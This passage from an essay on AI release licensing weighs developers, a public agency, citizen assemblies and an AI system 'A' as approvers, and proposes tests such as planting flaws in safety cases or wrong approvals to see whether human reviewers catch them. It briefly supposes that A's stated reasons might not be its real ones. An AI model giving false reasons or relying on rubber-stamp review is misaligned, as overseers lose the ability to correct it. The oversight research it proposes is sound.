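A more basic reason not to rely on such findings is that participants responded only to a description of politicians and AI deciding together. An arrangement in which politicians sign whatever the AI recommends also fits that description and might earn the same approval. The ratings measure how a procedure looks to participants, who had no way to know whether officials read the file, whether the reasons A gives are its real ones, or whether an objection can stop a release. Public opinion still matters in practice because a licensing system that most people reject is unlikely to last.

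### Evidence that would change each view

The claim that developers know their systems best would be stronger if outside reviewers with full access repeatedly found nothing important that the company had missed. The 2026 record at both Anthropic and OpenAI is evidence against it. Even a perfect record would support only the claim about what developers know.

A government could run a trial now, before it passes any licensing law, to see whether trained agency staff can find flaws that researchers have planted in a safety case. If the staff missed the flaws, or found them only after a typical release date had passed, defenders of a public authority would have reason to worry.

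A useful test of the view that the public must consent would be to give several assemblies and an agency the same finding about the same system. If the assemblies and the agency regularly reached the same decision, holding an assembly for every release would add little protection, though people who value consent for its own sake would still want one. If the assemblies kept refusing what the agency allowed, the agency could hardly claim to decide as the public would.

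Some people who oppose letting an AI accept the risk at all would change their minds if tests showed that reviewers from different companies miss different flaws, and that A's verdicts change when testers alter the evidence A called decisive. Others would not change their minds because of any test result, since they think someone must be answerable in a way no machine can be.

A simple experiment on the human reviewers could damage the authorization view more than the other views. Researchers could insert 50 approvals they know to be wrong into the files that officials and the tribunal receive, then count how many are stopped before the deadline. Stopping 45 would show that people can reverse A's decisions in practice, while stopping only two would show that the statute has in effect given A final approval.
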